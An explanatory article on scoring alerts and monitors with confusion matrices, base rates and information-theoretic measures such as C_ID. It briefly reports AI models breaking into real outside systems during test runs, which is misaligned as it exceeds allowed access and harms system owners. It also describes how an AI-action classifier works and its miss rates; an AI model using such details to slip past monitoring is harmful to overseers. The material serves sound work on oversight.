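# Measuring how informative AI warnings and anomaly flags are to human overseers

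## AI alerts, confusion matrices and base rates

An alert is a signal from an automated system that prompts a person to look at something. Examples include intrusion alarms on computer networks, warnings on hospital wards and fault indicators in factories. AI software can now also flag a probable bleed in a brain scan, or a programming agent that is about to delete the wrong files. The overseer, who receives alerts and decides what to do about them, rarely has time to inspect every case and looks mainly where the alerts point. An alert helps the overseer to the extent that it tracks the hazard, meaning the condition the overseer wants to know about, such as an intrusion, an illness or a misbehaving AI system. Researchers try to measure how well alerts track hazards using methods from medical testing, signal detection and information theory, starting with simple counts.

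### From event to response

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed a November 2021 break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre in Illinois. At 03:42 an attacker got into a database server through a user account that had no password, and no alert followed. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files and the server began to scan outside machines. It scanned 250 of them within five seconds, which set off the first alert. By 07:11 the network monitoring software had raised 1,101 alerts, all but one of them about the same server. An analyst then recognised the attack and cut the server off.

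The event in this chain is the scan. The detector turns it into a score, here the number of different machines one computer contacts in a few seconds. A rule compares the score with a threshold, and the detector raises an alert only if the score is higher. A person may then read the alert and act on it. The Illinois software uses predefined rules. A machine-learning detector replaces the count with a learned estimate, such as the probability of a tumour, and the rest of the chain stays the same.

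Information can be lost at any step. The break-in, the most important event of the night, matched no rule and so produced no alert. More than three hours passed before anyone acted on the alerts that did fire. About a month earlier, the same attacker had scanned the centre's machines on five separate days, which raised five alerts that drew no attention.

Somebody also has to choose the threshold. Lowering it catches more hazards but flags more harmless cases. Axelsson (1999) notes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, at the extreme, a detector that flags every event catches every intrusion but raises a false alarm on every innocent event.

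Most detectors track some part of the world, while a monitor is a detector that tracks an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sketches a medical example that includes both. An AI tool analyses head CT scans, gives each a probability of acute haemorrhage and highlights suspect regions for a radiologist. The monitor is software that flags the tool's possible misdiagnoses so that a senior radiologist can check them. The hazard for the CT tool is a bleed in the patient, whereas the hazard for the monitor is a mistake by the tool, which can also happen when the patient is healthy.

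Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a widely used monitor, a classifier that reviews the riskier actions of the company's programming agent, such as shell commands, before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so persuasive wording in those explanations cannot sway the verdict. It first makes a quick yes-or-no pass, with instructions to err toward blocking, then re-examines whatever it flagged in a slower pass with step-by-step reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Many of the blocks never reach a person. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user for permission, and the software falls back to manual approval only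 after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The classifier's error rates are therefore not the same quantity as the error rates of the alerts that users see.

### Anomalies and hazards

Designers of many detectors have few examples of the hazard, so they describe normal behaviour and flag departures from it. Axelsson defines this strategy as treating everything unusual for a given computer or user as suspect. An anomaly flag means that a case is unusual, but only a comparison with the hazard can show whether it is dangerous.

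Yang and colleagues sorted 14.4 million alerts in the Illinois records from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause. They found that at least 49% correctly matched the events their rules described but had innocent explanations. About 2.7 million came from outside security firms that the centre had engaged to probe its network. Another 2.6 million or so came mostly from failures in the logging software. A further 1.4 million arose because the centre hosts websites for its research partners under outside names, a pattern that also occurs when an intruder has taken over a machine.

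Attacks can also go unflagged. Thefts of a few credentials or meeting notes set off no relevant alerts. Seven of the eleven successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 involved existing user accounts, and because researchers log in to the centre from all over the world, an intruder with a valid password looks much like a travelling researcher.

Unusualness is still somewhat informative. When the researchers scored each machine by how rare its combination of alerts was on a given day, all three attacks they could test were among the outliers. Three attacks are too few to justify much more than further study.

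### Four counts

To score a detector against a hazard, evaluators sort cases by whether the hazard was present and whether the detector raised an alert. The resulting table of four counts is called a confusion matrix. For example, a detector might flag 90% of hazardous cases and 1% of harmless ones, for a hazard that is present in 1 case in 1,000. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are hazardous and 99,900 are harmless, which gives the following counts.

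| | Hazard present | Hazard absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 hits | 999 false alarms | 1,089 |
| Silence | 10 misses | 98,901 correct silences | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are hazardous (here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%). The detection rate is the share of hazardous cases that the detector flags (90 of 100, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags (999 of 99,900, or 1%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are hazardous (90 of 1,089, or about 8%).

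So roughly eleven out of twelve alerts are false, even though the detector's false positive rate is 1%. These two figures are easy to confuse because both describe false alarms, but they have different denominators. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert, and the overseer never sees most harmless cases. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here about one in twelve, so it describes the cases the overseer does see. Axelsson calls the false positive rate the "false alarm rate" and precision the "Bayesian detection rate".

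The alert is still informative at 8% precision. When it fires, the chance of a hazard is about 1 in 12, some 83 times higher than the 1 in 1,000 base rate. When it doesn't fire, the chance falls to about 1 in 9,900.

The table is hard to fill in for a real system, especially the misses, because people seldom investigate when there is no alert. In Illinois, the network alerts led staff to seven of the eleven attacks. The other four were found because account owners noticed something, or through other channels such as a mailing list for network administrators. An attack that nobody noticed would be counted as a true negative and make the detector look better than it is.

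### Why rare hazards produce mostly false alarms

The low precision in the example follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate. Then

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

With a base rate b = 0.001, a detection rate d = 0.9 and a false-alarm rate f = 0.01, true alerts make up 0.0009 of all cases and false alerts 0.00999, so precision is 8.3%. False alerts outnumber true ones even though f is small, because there are 999 harmless cases for every hazardous one. With d and f unchanged, precision rises to 91% if 1 case in 10 is hazardous and falls below 0.1% if 1 case in 100,000 is.

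People tend to overlook base rates, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson uses the standard medical example of a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

His argument about intrusion detection applies the same calculation to a small computer installation with a few dozen users. He assumes that it produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are intrusive. A detector that catches all of them and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records raises 20 true alarms and about 10 false ones, so two thirds of its alarms are real. With a detection rate of 70%, which he thinks more realistic, the share drops to 58%. If the false positive rate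 is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real even with perfect detection, and he thinks nobody will then care when the alarm goes off, a problem later writers call alarm fatigue.

Axelsson concludes that the false positive rate is what limits an intrusion detector, and he doubts that any detector could reach a rate as low as 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the intrusions. He acknowledges that his traffic figures were assumptions, but his argument depends only on intrusions being rare. In the running example, too, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead increases precision to 47%.

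Of the 14.4 million alerts that Yang and colleagues sorted, 1,114, or about 0.01%, belonged to successful attacks. The centre's software automatically blocked 45% of the alerts, leaving around 13,800 a day for a security team of nine. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI tools that screen such alerts, cites the 0.01% figure as evidence that Axelsson's constraint still holds a quarter of a century later.

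The figure is a precision, and the base rate among all the connections on the network is almost certainly far lower, since the connection logs are several orders of magnitude larger than the alert log. It comes from one research centre with an unusually open network, and the researchers could not explain 24% of the alerts, which may include attacks that nobody caught. Of the 1,114 true alerts, 1,101 came from a single database break-in in November 2021, and the other two attacks produced the remaining 13. If the attacker in that break-in had scanned more quietly, the share of true alerts would have been about a hundred times smaller. Most importantly, the figure depends on what counts as the hazard. Another 27% of the alerts came from real attackers who failed to get in, so more than a quarter of the alerts are true if the overseer wants to know about attempted attacks, but fewer than one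 in ten thousand are if only successful attacks count.

Searches for misbehaving AI face the same base-rate problem. In September 2026, Anthropic described a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training of AI models, for cases in which a model had broken into real outside systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents the company already knew about, which spanned seven test runs, and no others as serious. Internet access was a sensible thing to look for, but fewer than one in a million flagged transcripts contained an incident of that severity.

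Two-stage searches are a common answer to the problem because the second stage starts from a higher base rate. In the running example, 1 in 12 alerts is a hazardous case. If those 1,089 alerts go through a second detector with the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, 81 hits and about 10 false alarms remain, a precision of 89%. The second stage also misses nine hazardous cases that the first had caught. Independence is a generous assumption, since detectors often make mistakes on the same cases.

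### The trouble with accuracy

Accuracy, the most familiar score for a classifier, is the share of all cases it gets right. The detector in the running example has 90 hits and 98,901 correct silences out of 100,000 cases, so its accuracy is 99.0%. A detector that never fires would miss all 100 hazards but get every other case right, for an accuracy of 99.9%. It scores higher because accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a hit. When hazards are rare, almost all cases are harmless, and the working detector's 999 false alarms outweigh its 90 hits.

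The other rates are also misleading on their own. A detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, and one that flags nothing has a false positive rate of 0%. A detector that flags only the most obvious intrusion of the year has a precision of 100%.

Quoting the detection rate and the false positive rate together fixes these problems, but it often doesn't show which of two detectors is better. In Anthropic's tests of the Claude Code classifier, the quick pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones, while the two passes together blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 1% of the quick pass's blocks would be justified, against about 17% for the full pipeline, but the quick pass would let through fewer than half as many dangerous actions. It would help to have a single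 figure that accounts for both error rates and the base rate, and that is zero for a detector that always fires or never does. Mutual information, the average number of bits by which an alert or its absence reduces uncertainty about the hazard, has these properties.

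## How many bits an alert carries

Mutual information comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to analyse electronic communication. The theory suits alerts because a detector resembles a noisy telephone line. The detector's input is the true state of a case, its output is an alert or silence, and the overseer has to infer the input from the output.

### Surprise and entropy

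The surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p, measured in bits. A fair coin that lands heads has a surprise of 1 bit, an event with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certain event has 0 bits. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* (Benish, 2020) explains that the formula uses a logarithm because only a logarithm both gives rarer events more surprise and makes the surprises of two independent events add up.

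In the running example, 1 case in 1,000 is hazardous. Finding out that a case is hazardous therefore brings 9.97 bits of surprise, and finding out that it is harmless brings 0.0014 bits. Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

H = 0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014 = 0.0114 bits

The entropy is low because an overseer who assumes every case is harmless is right 999 times in 1,000. A hazard with even odds would have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no variable.

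Benish also describes entropy as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to learn the answer, when each question has even odds. The average in the running example can be as low as 0.0114 questions per case because one question can cover many cases. The question "Is there any hazard among these 693 cases?" has almost exactly even odds. For 100,000 cases, about 1,141 well-chosen questions would be enough on average to find every hazard.

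### The uncertainty that remains

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about the hazard once the overseer has seen the detector's output. After an alert in the running example, the probability of a hazard is 8.3%, which has an entropy of 0.411 bits. After a silence it is about 0.01%, with an entropy of 0.0015 bits. Alerts make up 1.089% of cases and silences 98.911%, so the weighted average is

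0.01089 × 0.411 + 0.98911 × 0.0015 = 0.0060 bits

Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies, 0.01141 − 0.00595 = 0.00546 bits. Dividing it by the hazard's entropy gives an uncertainty coefficient of 0.48. On average, the detector removes a little under half of the overseer's uncertainty, equivalent to 546 of those 1,141 questions.

Detectors that always fire, never fire, or flag hazardous and harmless cases at the same rate score zero bits, because their output leaves the probability of a hazard at the base rate.

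An equivalent formula builds the same total from the four cells of the confusion matrix. For each cell, take the probability that the overseer should give to the true state after seeing the output, divide it by the probability before, and take the logarithm. Then weight each result by the cell's share of cases:

| Outcome | Share of cases | Bits per such case | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
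| Hit | 0.090% | +6.37 | +0.0057 |
| Miss | 0.010% | −3.31 | −0.0003 |
| False alarm | 0.999% | −0.12 | −0.0012 |
| Correct silence | 98.901% | +0.0013 | +0.0013 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0055 |

Misses and false alarms have negative values because they move the overseer's beliefs away from the truth. Each false alarm loses only 0.12 bits if the overseer knows the base rate, because they still consider the flagged case 92% likely to be harmless. An overseer who believed every alert would lose far more.

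### One alert and one silence

Mutual information is an average over all cases, and nearly all of them are silences. To find what a particular alert provides, Benish uses relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the output moves the probability of a hazard from b to p, the information gained is

p × log₂(p / b) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) / (1 − b))

For an alert, b is 0.001 and p is 0.083, which gives 0.41 bits. A silence gives about 0.001 bits, some 430 times less. Multiplying each value by its output's frequency and adding the results gives the mutual information. Alerts, which are about 1% of outputs, contribute 0.0045 bits, or 83% of the total, and silences contribute 0.0010 bits.

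Proof that a case is hazardous would provide 9.97 bits, and an alert provides 4% of that. Proof that a case is harmless would provide only 0.0014 bits, and a silence provides two thirds of that. Silences in this example are about as reassuring as they could be because hazards were already so unlikely.

An informative alert can also leave the overseer less certain. The running example's alert raises the entropy from 0.011 to 0.41 bits, because the overseer's judgment changes from "almost certainly harmless" to "probably harmless". In Benish's example, a screening test raises the probability of disease from 0.5% to 50%. The doctor has gained 2.8 bits of information but is now as uncertain as possible about the diagnosis.

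*Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement* (Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti, 2022) describes a dispute over this point in medicine. In 1990, Asch and colleagues considered a positive test that raises the probability of disease from 10% to 90%. Entropy is the same at both probabilities, so subtracting one from the other suggests that the test provided no information, and they blamed information theory for this. The mistake was the subtraction, which works for the average over all results but not for a single result. Relative entropy, which Benish proposed for this purpose in 1999, gives 2.5 bits.

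Benish notes that two people with different prior estimates get different amounts of information from the same result. If 1 case in 10 were hazardous, the running example's alert would provide 2.6 bits instead of 0.41. The number of bits doesn't depend on the stakes, so learning that a patient with even odds of survival has died provides 1 bit, the same as learning the result of a coin toss.

### C_ID, the version for intrusion detection

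Computer security has its own name for the uncertainty coefficient. Gu, Fogla and colleagues, in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* (2006), called it the intrusion detection capability, or C_ID:

C_ID = mutual information / entropy of the hazard

C_ID was designed to combine the detection rate, the false positive rate and the base rate in one number without relying on estimates of what errors cost, which its designers considered too subjective. By convention, C_ID is 1 if the hazard is always or never present, since there is nothing to find out, and 0 if the detector flags a larger share of harmless cases than of hazardous ones. Mutual information alone would not penalise such a detector, because a reliably wrong alarm is as informative as a reliably right one if the overseer knows to reverse it.

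Some fields divide mutual information by different quantities, such as the entropy of the output or the joint entropy of output and hazard. Gu and colleagues rejected both because, they argue, the resulting scores barely change when the miss rate does. Intrusions are so rare, and false alarms so common, that the entropy of the output is far larger than that of the hazard. In the running example, the output's entropy is 0.087 bits and the hazard's is 0.011, so dividing by the output's entropy gives 0.06 instead of 0.48.

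That objection is weaker than it looks, because both scores change by about the same proportion. If the running example's miss rate falls from 10% to 1%, C_ID rises by 18% and the alternative by 17%. A better reason to divide by the hazard's entropy is that the detector cannot influence it. A detector can shrink the entropy of its own output by hardly ever firing, which raises the alternative score. For example, a detector that catches 1% of hazards and never raises a false alarm has a C_ID of 0.009, but its mutual information divided by the entropy of its output is 0.55, nearly nine times the running example's score.

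### Why false positives dominate

Gu and colleagues give an example with a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and a detector whose false positive and miss rates are both 10%. Its C_ID is 0.14. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% raises C_ID to 0.31, while cutting the miss rate to 1% instead raises it only to 0.18.

An approximation shows where the difference comes from. When hazards are much rarer than false alarms, C_ID is close to

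[d × log₂(d / f) + (1 − d) × log₂((1 − d) / (1 − f))] / [log₂(1 / b) + 1.44]

where d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and b the base rate. The denominator is 18.05 at 1 in 100,000. The numerator is 2.5 for the original detector, 5.5 after the cut in false positives and 3.2 after the cut in misses, which reproduces all three published values. The false positive rate sits inside a logarithm with no upper limit, so every tenfold cut adds about 3.3 × d bits to the numerator. The detection rate can only rise from 90% to 100%, and there is little left to gain.

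The effect persists with less extreme numbers. In the running example, a tenfold cut in false positives raises C_ID from 0.48 to 0.70, while a tenfold cut in misses raises it to 0.56. In a longer technical report, *An Information-Theoretic Measure of Intrusion Detection Capability*, Gu, Fogla and colleagues prove that when the base rate is close to zero and the detector is better than chance, a small reduction in the false positive rate improves C_ID more than an equal reduction in the miss rate. In the running example, the improvement is about 13 times as large.

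These results agree with Axelsson's conclusion that false positives are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. But C_ID also depends on misses, which hardly affect precision when hazards are rare, so the two measures can rank a pair of detectors in opposite orders.

### Choosing a threshold

Gu and colleagues propose choosing a threshold by computing C_ID at every available setting and taking the highest. They illustrate the method with a detector from a 1998 evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which the base rate was 43 in 660,000. A fitted curve links the detector's two rates, and three points along it show how the search works:

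| False positive rate | Detection rate | C_ID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 47% | 0.34 |
| 0.03% | 68% | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | 69% | 0.39 |

Raising the false alarm rate from 0.01% to 0.03% raises the detection rate by 21 percentage points. Raising it further to 0.1% adds one more point and more than triples the false alarms, so C_ID falls. C_ID peaks near a false alarm rate of 0.03%. A second detector from the same evaluation has a lower peak, 0.24, and Gu and colleagues conclude that the first is better, because the peaks show each detector at its best setting.

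They also tested PAYL, a program that learns the usual mix of characters in web traffic and flags packets that depart from it. On about six hours of campus traffic with attacks mixed in, PAYL's detection rate kept rising slowly as they lowered the threshold, so an analyst looking only at that rate might keep lowering it. C_ID peaked at 0.033, with a detection rate of 11% and a false positive rate of 0.07%. With about 1 attack packet in 100,000, only about 1 alert in 650 would be real at that setting. Even at a detector's most informative threshold, almost all alerts may be false.

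In a follow-up paper, *Towards an Information-Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Intrusion Detection Systems*, Gu, Fogla and colleagues ran PAYL on requests to a campus web server, again with injected attacks. The best C_ID was 0.74, with a detection rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 0.16%. The higher base rate, about 1 in 1,200, explains some of the jump from 0.033, but most of it comes from attacks that PAYL could recognise. A published C_ID therefore depends on the test set as well as the detector.

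Medical researchers reached the same method earlier. Benish reports that Metz, Goodenough and Rossmann suggested in 1973 scoring a radiographic system by the highest mutual information it reaches at any threshold. Later authors, including Somoza and Mossman, used that maximum to choose the cutoff between normal and abnormal results.

### What thresholds and features throw away

Even the best threshold discards information, because the overseer sees only whether the score was above it. In an example from Benish, 20% of patients are ill, and the test scores of ill and healthy patients follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. The best cutoff yields 0.071 bits per patient, about a third less than the 0.106 bits from the exact score.

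Real tests show similar losses. Diamond and colleagues studied exercise electrocardiograms, used to look for heart disease, and Benish reworks their data. One part of the trace dips in many patients with diseased arteries. A dip of at least 1 mm, the cutoff for a positive result, occurs in 65% of patients with significant disease and 15% of those without. But a dip of 2.5 mm or more is 39 times as common in patients with disease as in those without, while one between 1 and 1.5 mm is only about twice as common. Giving all dips of at least 1 mm the same "positive" label again loses about a third of the information for most base rates.

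Some of the loss happens before the threshold, when a detector reduces an event to a few measured features. Gu and colleagues divide the possible feature patterns into those that occur only in harmless cases, only in attacks, or in both. No classifier can separate harmless cases from attacks that share the same pattern. C_ID therefore equals the share of the hazard's entropy that the features preserve, minus the share the classifier then loses. A better classifier would not help against intruders who log in with valid passwords, as in Illinois, but an additional feature might.

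### Adding a second detector

Two detectors together usually provide less information than the sum of what each provides alone, because their information partly overlaps. Benish uses a study of 1,057 patients with suspected blood clots in the legs, 190 of whom had one. Before testing, the uncertainty (entropy) about whether a patient had a clot was 0.680 bits. A risk score based on the medical history and examination provided 0.111 bits, and a blood test provided 0.125. Together they provided 0.197 bits, 0.039 less than the sum, and 71% of the uncertainty remained.

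The overlap can also be negative, which means that two tests together provide more information than the sum of their separate contributions. In a hypothetical example that Benish constructs, two tests provide 0.281 and 0.083 bits separately but 0.424 bits together, because the combination of results gives information that neither result gives alone.

In the running example, adding a second detector with the same error rates and independent mistakes would raise the uncertainty coefficient from 0.48 to 0.73 if the overseer received an alert only when both detectors fired. The coefficient would be 0.81 if the overseer could see both outputs in every case, because a case flagged by only one detector is still more suspicious than average.

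Mages, Almgren and Rohner (2022) extended C_ID to chains of detectors in *Towards an information-theoretic framework of intrusion detection for composed systems*, and found that setting each detector to its own best threshold does not necessarily maximise the information from the whole chain.

### Channel capacity and the base rate

The uncertainty coefficient of a detector changes with its surroundings, even if its error rates stay the same. The running example's detector gives these results:

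| Base rate | Mutual information per case | Uncertainty coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.35 bits | 0.74 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0055 bits | 0.48 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000055 bits | 0.31 |

Dividing by the hazard's entropy removes most of the variation, but the same product could still score 0.74 at one hospital and 0.48 at another. A buyer might want a figure that depends only on the detector.

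Benish (2010), in *The Channel Capacity of a Binary Diagnostic Test*, proposes rating tests by channel capacity, which engineers use to rate communication lines. A detector's channel capacity is the highest mutual information it can reach at any base rate. Benish derived a formula for it that needs only the detection rate and the false positive rate. Capacity runs from 0 bits for a test no better than a coin toss to 1 bit for a perfect one. A test that is right 89% of the time for both the sick and the healthy has a capacity of only half a bit.

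The running example's detector has a capacity of 0.72 bits, which it would reach if 47% of cases were hazardous. At the actual base rate of 1 in 1,000, it delivers less than 1% of that. Most overseers of rare hazards will never see the conditions that capacity describes, and it can mislead them about which detector to choose. Capacity gives misses and false positives equal weight, so it stays the same if the two error rates are swapped. In Gu and colleagues' example, one improved detector has 1% false positives and 10% misses, and the other has the reverse. Both have a capacity of 0.72 bits, but at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 their C_ID values are 0.31 and 0.18, respectively.

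Another way to remove the base rate is to average over it. Casagrande and colleagues describe the information ratio, which averages mutual information over all base rates from 0 to 1 and divides by the average for a perfect test. They calculated ratios of 0.14, 0.11 and 0.17 for three radiologists who judged from scans whether prostate cancer had spread beyond the gland. The radiologist with the highest ratio was also the most informative at every base rate. But like capacity, the ratio can hide differences that depend on the base rate. A test that catches half of all cases with no false alarms has the same information ratio as one that catches every case and flags half of the healthy, although the first is more informative whenever the base rate is below 50%.

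An overseer with even a rough idea of the base rate should use it. Capacity is more useful to someone who must describe a detector before knowing where it will run.

### Estimating the numbers from data

So far the probabilities have been given, but an evaluator has only counts from a test. The simplest approach is to put the observed frequencies into the formulas as if they were the true probabilities, which gives what statisticians call the plug-in estimate. According to *Estimating the Mutual Information between Two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples*, this estimate is typically too high unless every combination of outcomes has occurred many times.

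Chance alone can give a useless detector a positive score, because mutual information cannot be negative. Suppose a detector flags 1% of cases at random in a test with 100 hazards. On average it would flag one hazard, but by luck it may flag none or three. Either result makes the alerts look related to the hazard and raises the score above zero. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* therefore recommends significance tests when comparing two information values.

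*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the bias for large samples as (r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n, where r is the number of possible hazard states, s is the number of possible detector outputs and n is the number of cases. Dividing by 0.693 converts the result to bits. With two states, two outputs and 100,000 cases, the bias is 0.000007 bits, about a tenth of a percent of the running example's mutual information. With the same number of cases, a detector with 50 kinds of alert plus silence would have 50 times as much bias.

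Subtracting the bias works only if the data are plentiful. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a study of neural networks, applied the same correction to well-filled and sparse tables. In the well-filled tables, the correction averaged 0.11 bits, less than the variation between repeated runs. In the sparse ones, it averaged 3.7 bits and pushed some estimates below zero, which is impossible for mutual information. A negative estimate at least shows that the correction has failed, but some of the more elaborate corrections in the same comparison failed with no visible sign.

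For a simple alert on a rare hazard, the bias matters much less than the small number of hazards in the test. Gu and colleagues use the standard interval for a measured error rate e, which is e ± 2.58 × √(e(1 − e) / n) for 99% confidence. For the miss rate, n is the number of hazardous cases. With 100 hazards and a measured detection rate of 90%, the true rate could be anywhere from 82% to 98%, and the running example's uncertainty coefficient could lie between 0.42 and 0.55. The resulting error in mutual information is up to about a hundred times the bias. With 10 hazards, the coefficient's range is roughly 0.30 to 0.58, and the interval for the detection rate extends past 100%, a sign that the formula has become unreliable. Adding a million harmless cases would make the estimate of the false positive rate more precise but leave the coefficient's range almost unchanged.

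A small sample can be enough to show which of two classifiers is more informative when the gap between them is wide. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, Anthropic's test results for the Claude Code classifier would give uncertainty coefficients of 0.26 for the quick pass alone and 0.51 for the full pipeline with both passes. The tests included only 52 dangerous cases, so a 95% interval for the pipeline's miss rate runs from about 7% to 27%, which puts its coefficient between 0.43 and 0.60. Even a quick pass that missed nothing would reach only 0.31. On these figures, the full pipeline is more informative, although it lets more dangerous actions through.

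The base rate has to be estimated separately, because hazards are often far more common in test sets than in real life. If an evaluator tested the running example's detector on equal numbers of hazardous and harmless cases and computed the uncertainty coefficient directly from the results, the coefficient would be 0.72 instead of 0.48. Gu and colleagues used a public data set in which 80% of the test connections were attacks, so they copied each normal connection 4,000 times to bring the base rate down to about 1 in 1,000. Copying corrects the base rate but adds no evidence about the false positive rate. Putting the measured error rates and a separate estimate of the base rate into the formula has the same effect.

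The base rate for the same traffic also depends on whether a detector judges packets or connections, because one intrusion may involve thousands of packets but only one connection. Gu and colleagues recommend converting to the same unit before comparing detectors, for example by treating a connection as malicious if any of its packets is.

For a detector already in use, they estimate the base rate from the share of cases that raise an alert:

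b = (alert rate − f) / (d − f)

They used this formula to adjust PAYL's threshold as the share of attacks changed, and the adjusted version had a higher C_ID than any fixed threshold they tried. The method needs a very accurate false positive rate when hazards are rare. In the running example, the alert rate is 1.089%, and nearly all alerts are false alarms. An evaluator who thought the false positive rate was 0.9% instead of 1% would estimate a base rate of 2 in 1,000, double the true value, and one who thought it was 1.1% would get a negative estimate. For such cases, Gu and colleagues suggest a more cautious method: set a plausible range for each of the three rates and report the lowest C_ID that any combination produces.

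## Other scores from the same confusion matrix

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, list 22 scores, not including mutual information, that an evaluator can compute from a confusion matrix. They sort these into 11 that change when the base rate changes but the detector's two error rates stay the same, and 11 that don't.

That test accounts for much of the disagreement between scores. The scores differ little when half of all cases are hazardous, but they diverge when hazards are rare. With half of cases hazardous, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds correlations of at least 0.99 between plain accuracy and several of its supposed replacements across 231 combinations of error rates.

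### Scores that ignore the base rate

Youden's J, which machine-learning papers often call informedness, is the detection rate d minus the false positive rate f. In the running example:

J = d − f = 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89

J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for any detector that flags hazardous and harmless cases equally often, including one that always fires or never does. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the true negative rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the detector leaves alone:

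balanced accuracy = (d + 1 − f) / 2 = 0.945

This is just (J + 1) / 2, so the two scores always rank detectors in the same order.

A third score multiplies the two rates instead of averaging them:

d × (1 − f) = 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891

The product of sensitivity and specificity, 0.891, is the chance that the detector judges both a random hazardous case and a random harmless case correctly. Its square root, 0.944, is the geometric mean, or g-mean. J equals the product minus the chance of getting both cases wrong (0.891 − 0.001). A useless detector that flags cases by coin toss has a J of 0 but a product of 0.25.

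All three scores give a percentage point of detection about the same weight as a percentage point of false positives, which is hard to justify when hazards are rare. Suppose a lower threshold raised the running example's detection rate from 90% to 92% and its false positive rate from 1% to 2%. J would improve from 0.89 to 0.90, but in 100,000 cases the overseer would get two more hits and 999 more false alarms.

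### Scores that depend on it

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. In counts:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms) = 180 / 1,189 = 0.15

The F1 formula leaves out correct silences. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 90 hits, 10 misses and 10 false alarms, where F1 is 0.90 whether there are no correct silences or 10,000. For alerts this can be an advantage, since the number of correct silences often depends on an arbitrary choice, such as whether to count packets or connections. But the F1 of a useless detector changes with the base rate. A detector that always fires gets 0.002 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and 0.67 at 1 in 2.

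The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary statistical correlation between hazard and alert, with each coded as 0 or 1. It is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, show that it equals J times a factor that depends on the base rate b and the alert rate a:

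MCC = J × √[b(1 − b) / (a(1 − a))] = 0.89 × 0.305 = 0.27

The factor is small here because the detector fires about eleven times as often as hazards occur. MCC is also the geometric mean of J and a matching score based on what the overseer sees (precision plus the share of silences that are correct, minus 1). A high MCC therefore requires both low error rates and alerts that are mostly true. Chicco and Jurman (2020) make this their main argument for MCC in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*.

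Chicco and colleagues write that it might be best to ignore MCC if the base rate in the test set doesn't match the one where the detector will run.

### Other scores built on entropy

The uncertainty coefficient divides mutual information by the entropy of the hazard. Hu, He and Yuan (2011), in *Information-Theoretic Measures for Objective Evaluation of Classifications*, list several alternatives, including one that divides by the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about hazard and output together. In the running example this score is 0.0055 / 0.0926 = 0.06. Most of the joint entropy, 0.081 bits, is uncertainty about the detector's output once the truth is known, and nearly all of that comes from false alarms. The score measures how closely alerts and hazards match each other, which is reasonable for comparing two radiologists reading the same scans. It is less useful for an overseer, who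 wants to learn about the hazard and doesn't need to predict the alarm.

Hu and colleagues also prove that none of these ratios reliably rises as a detector gets more cases right. In one of their examples, a detector flags 40% of both harmless and hazardous cases, so it scores zero. If it flagged none of the hazardous cases, its score would rise, because an alert would then show for certain that a case was harmless.

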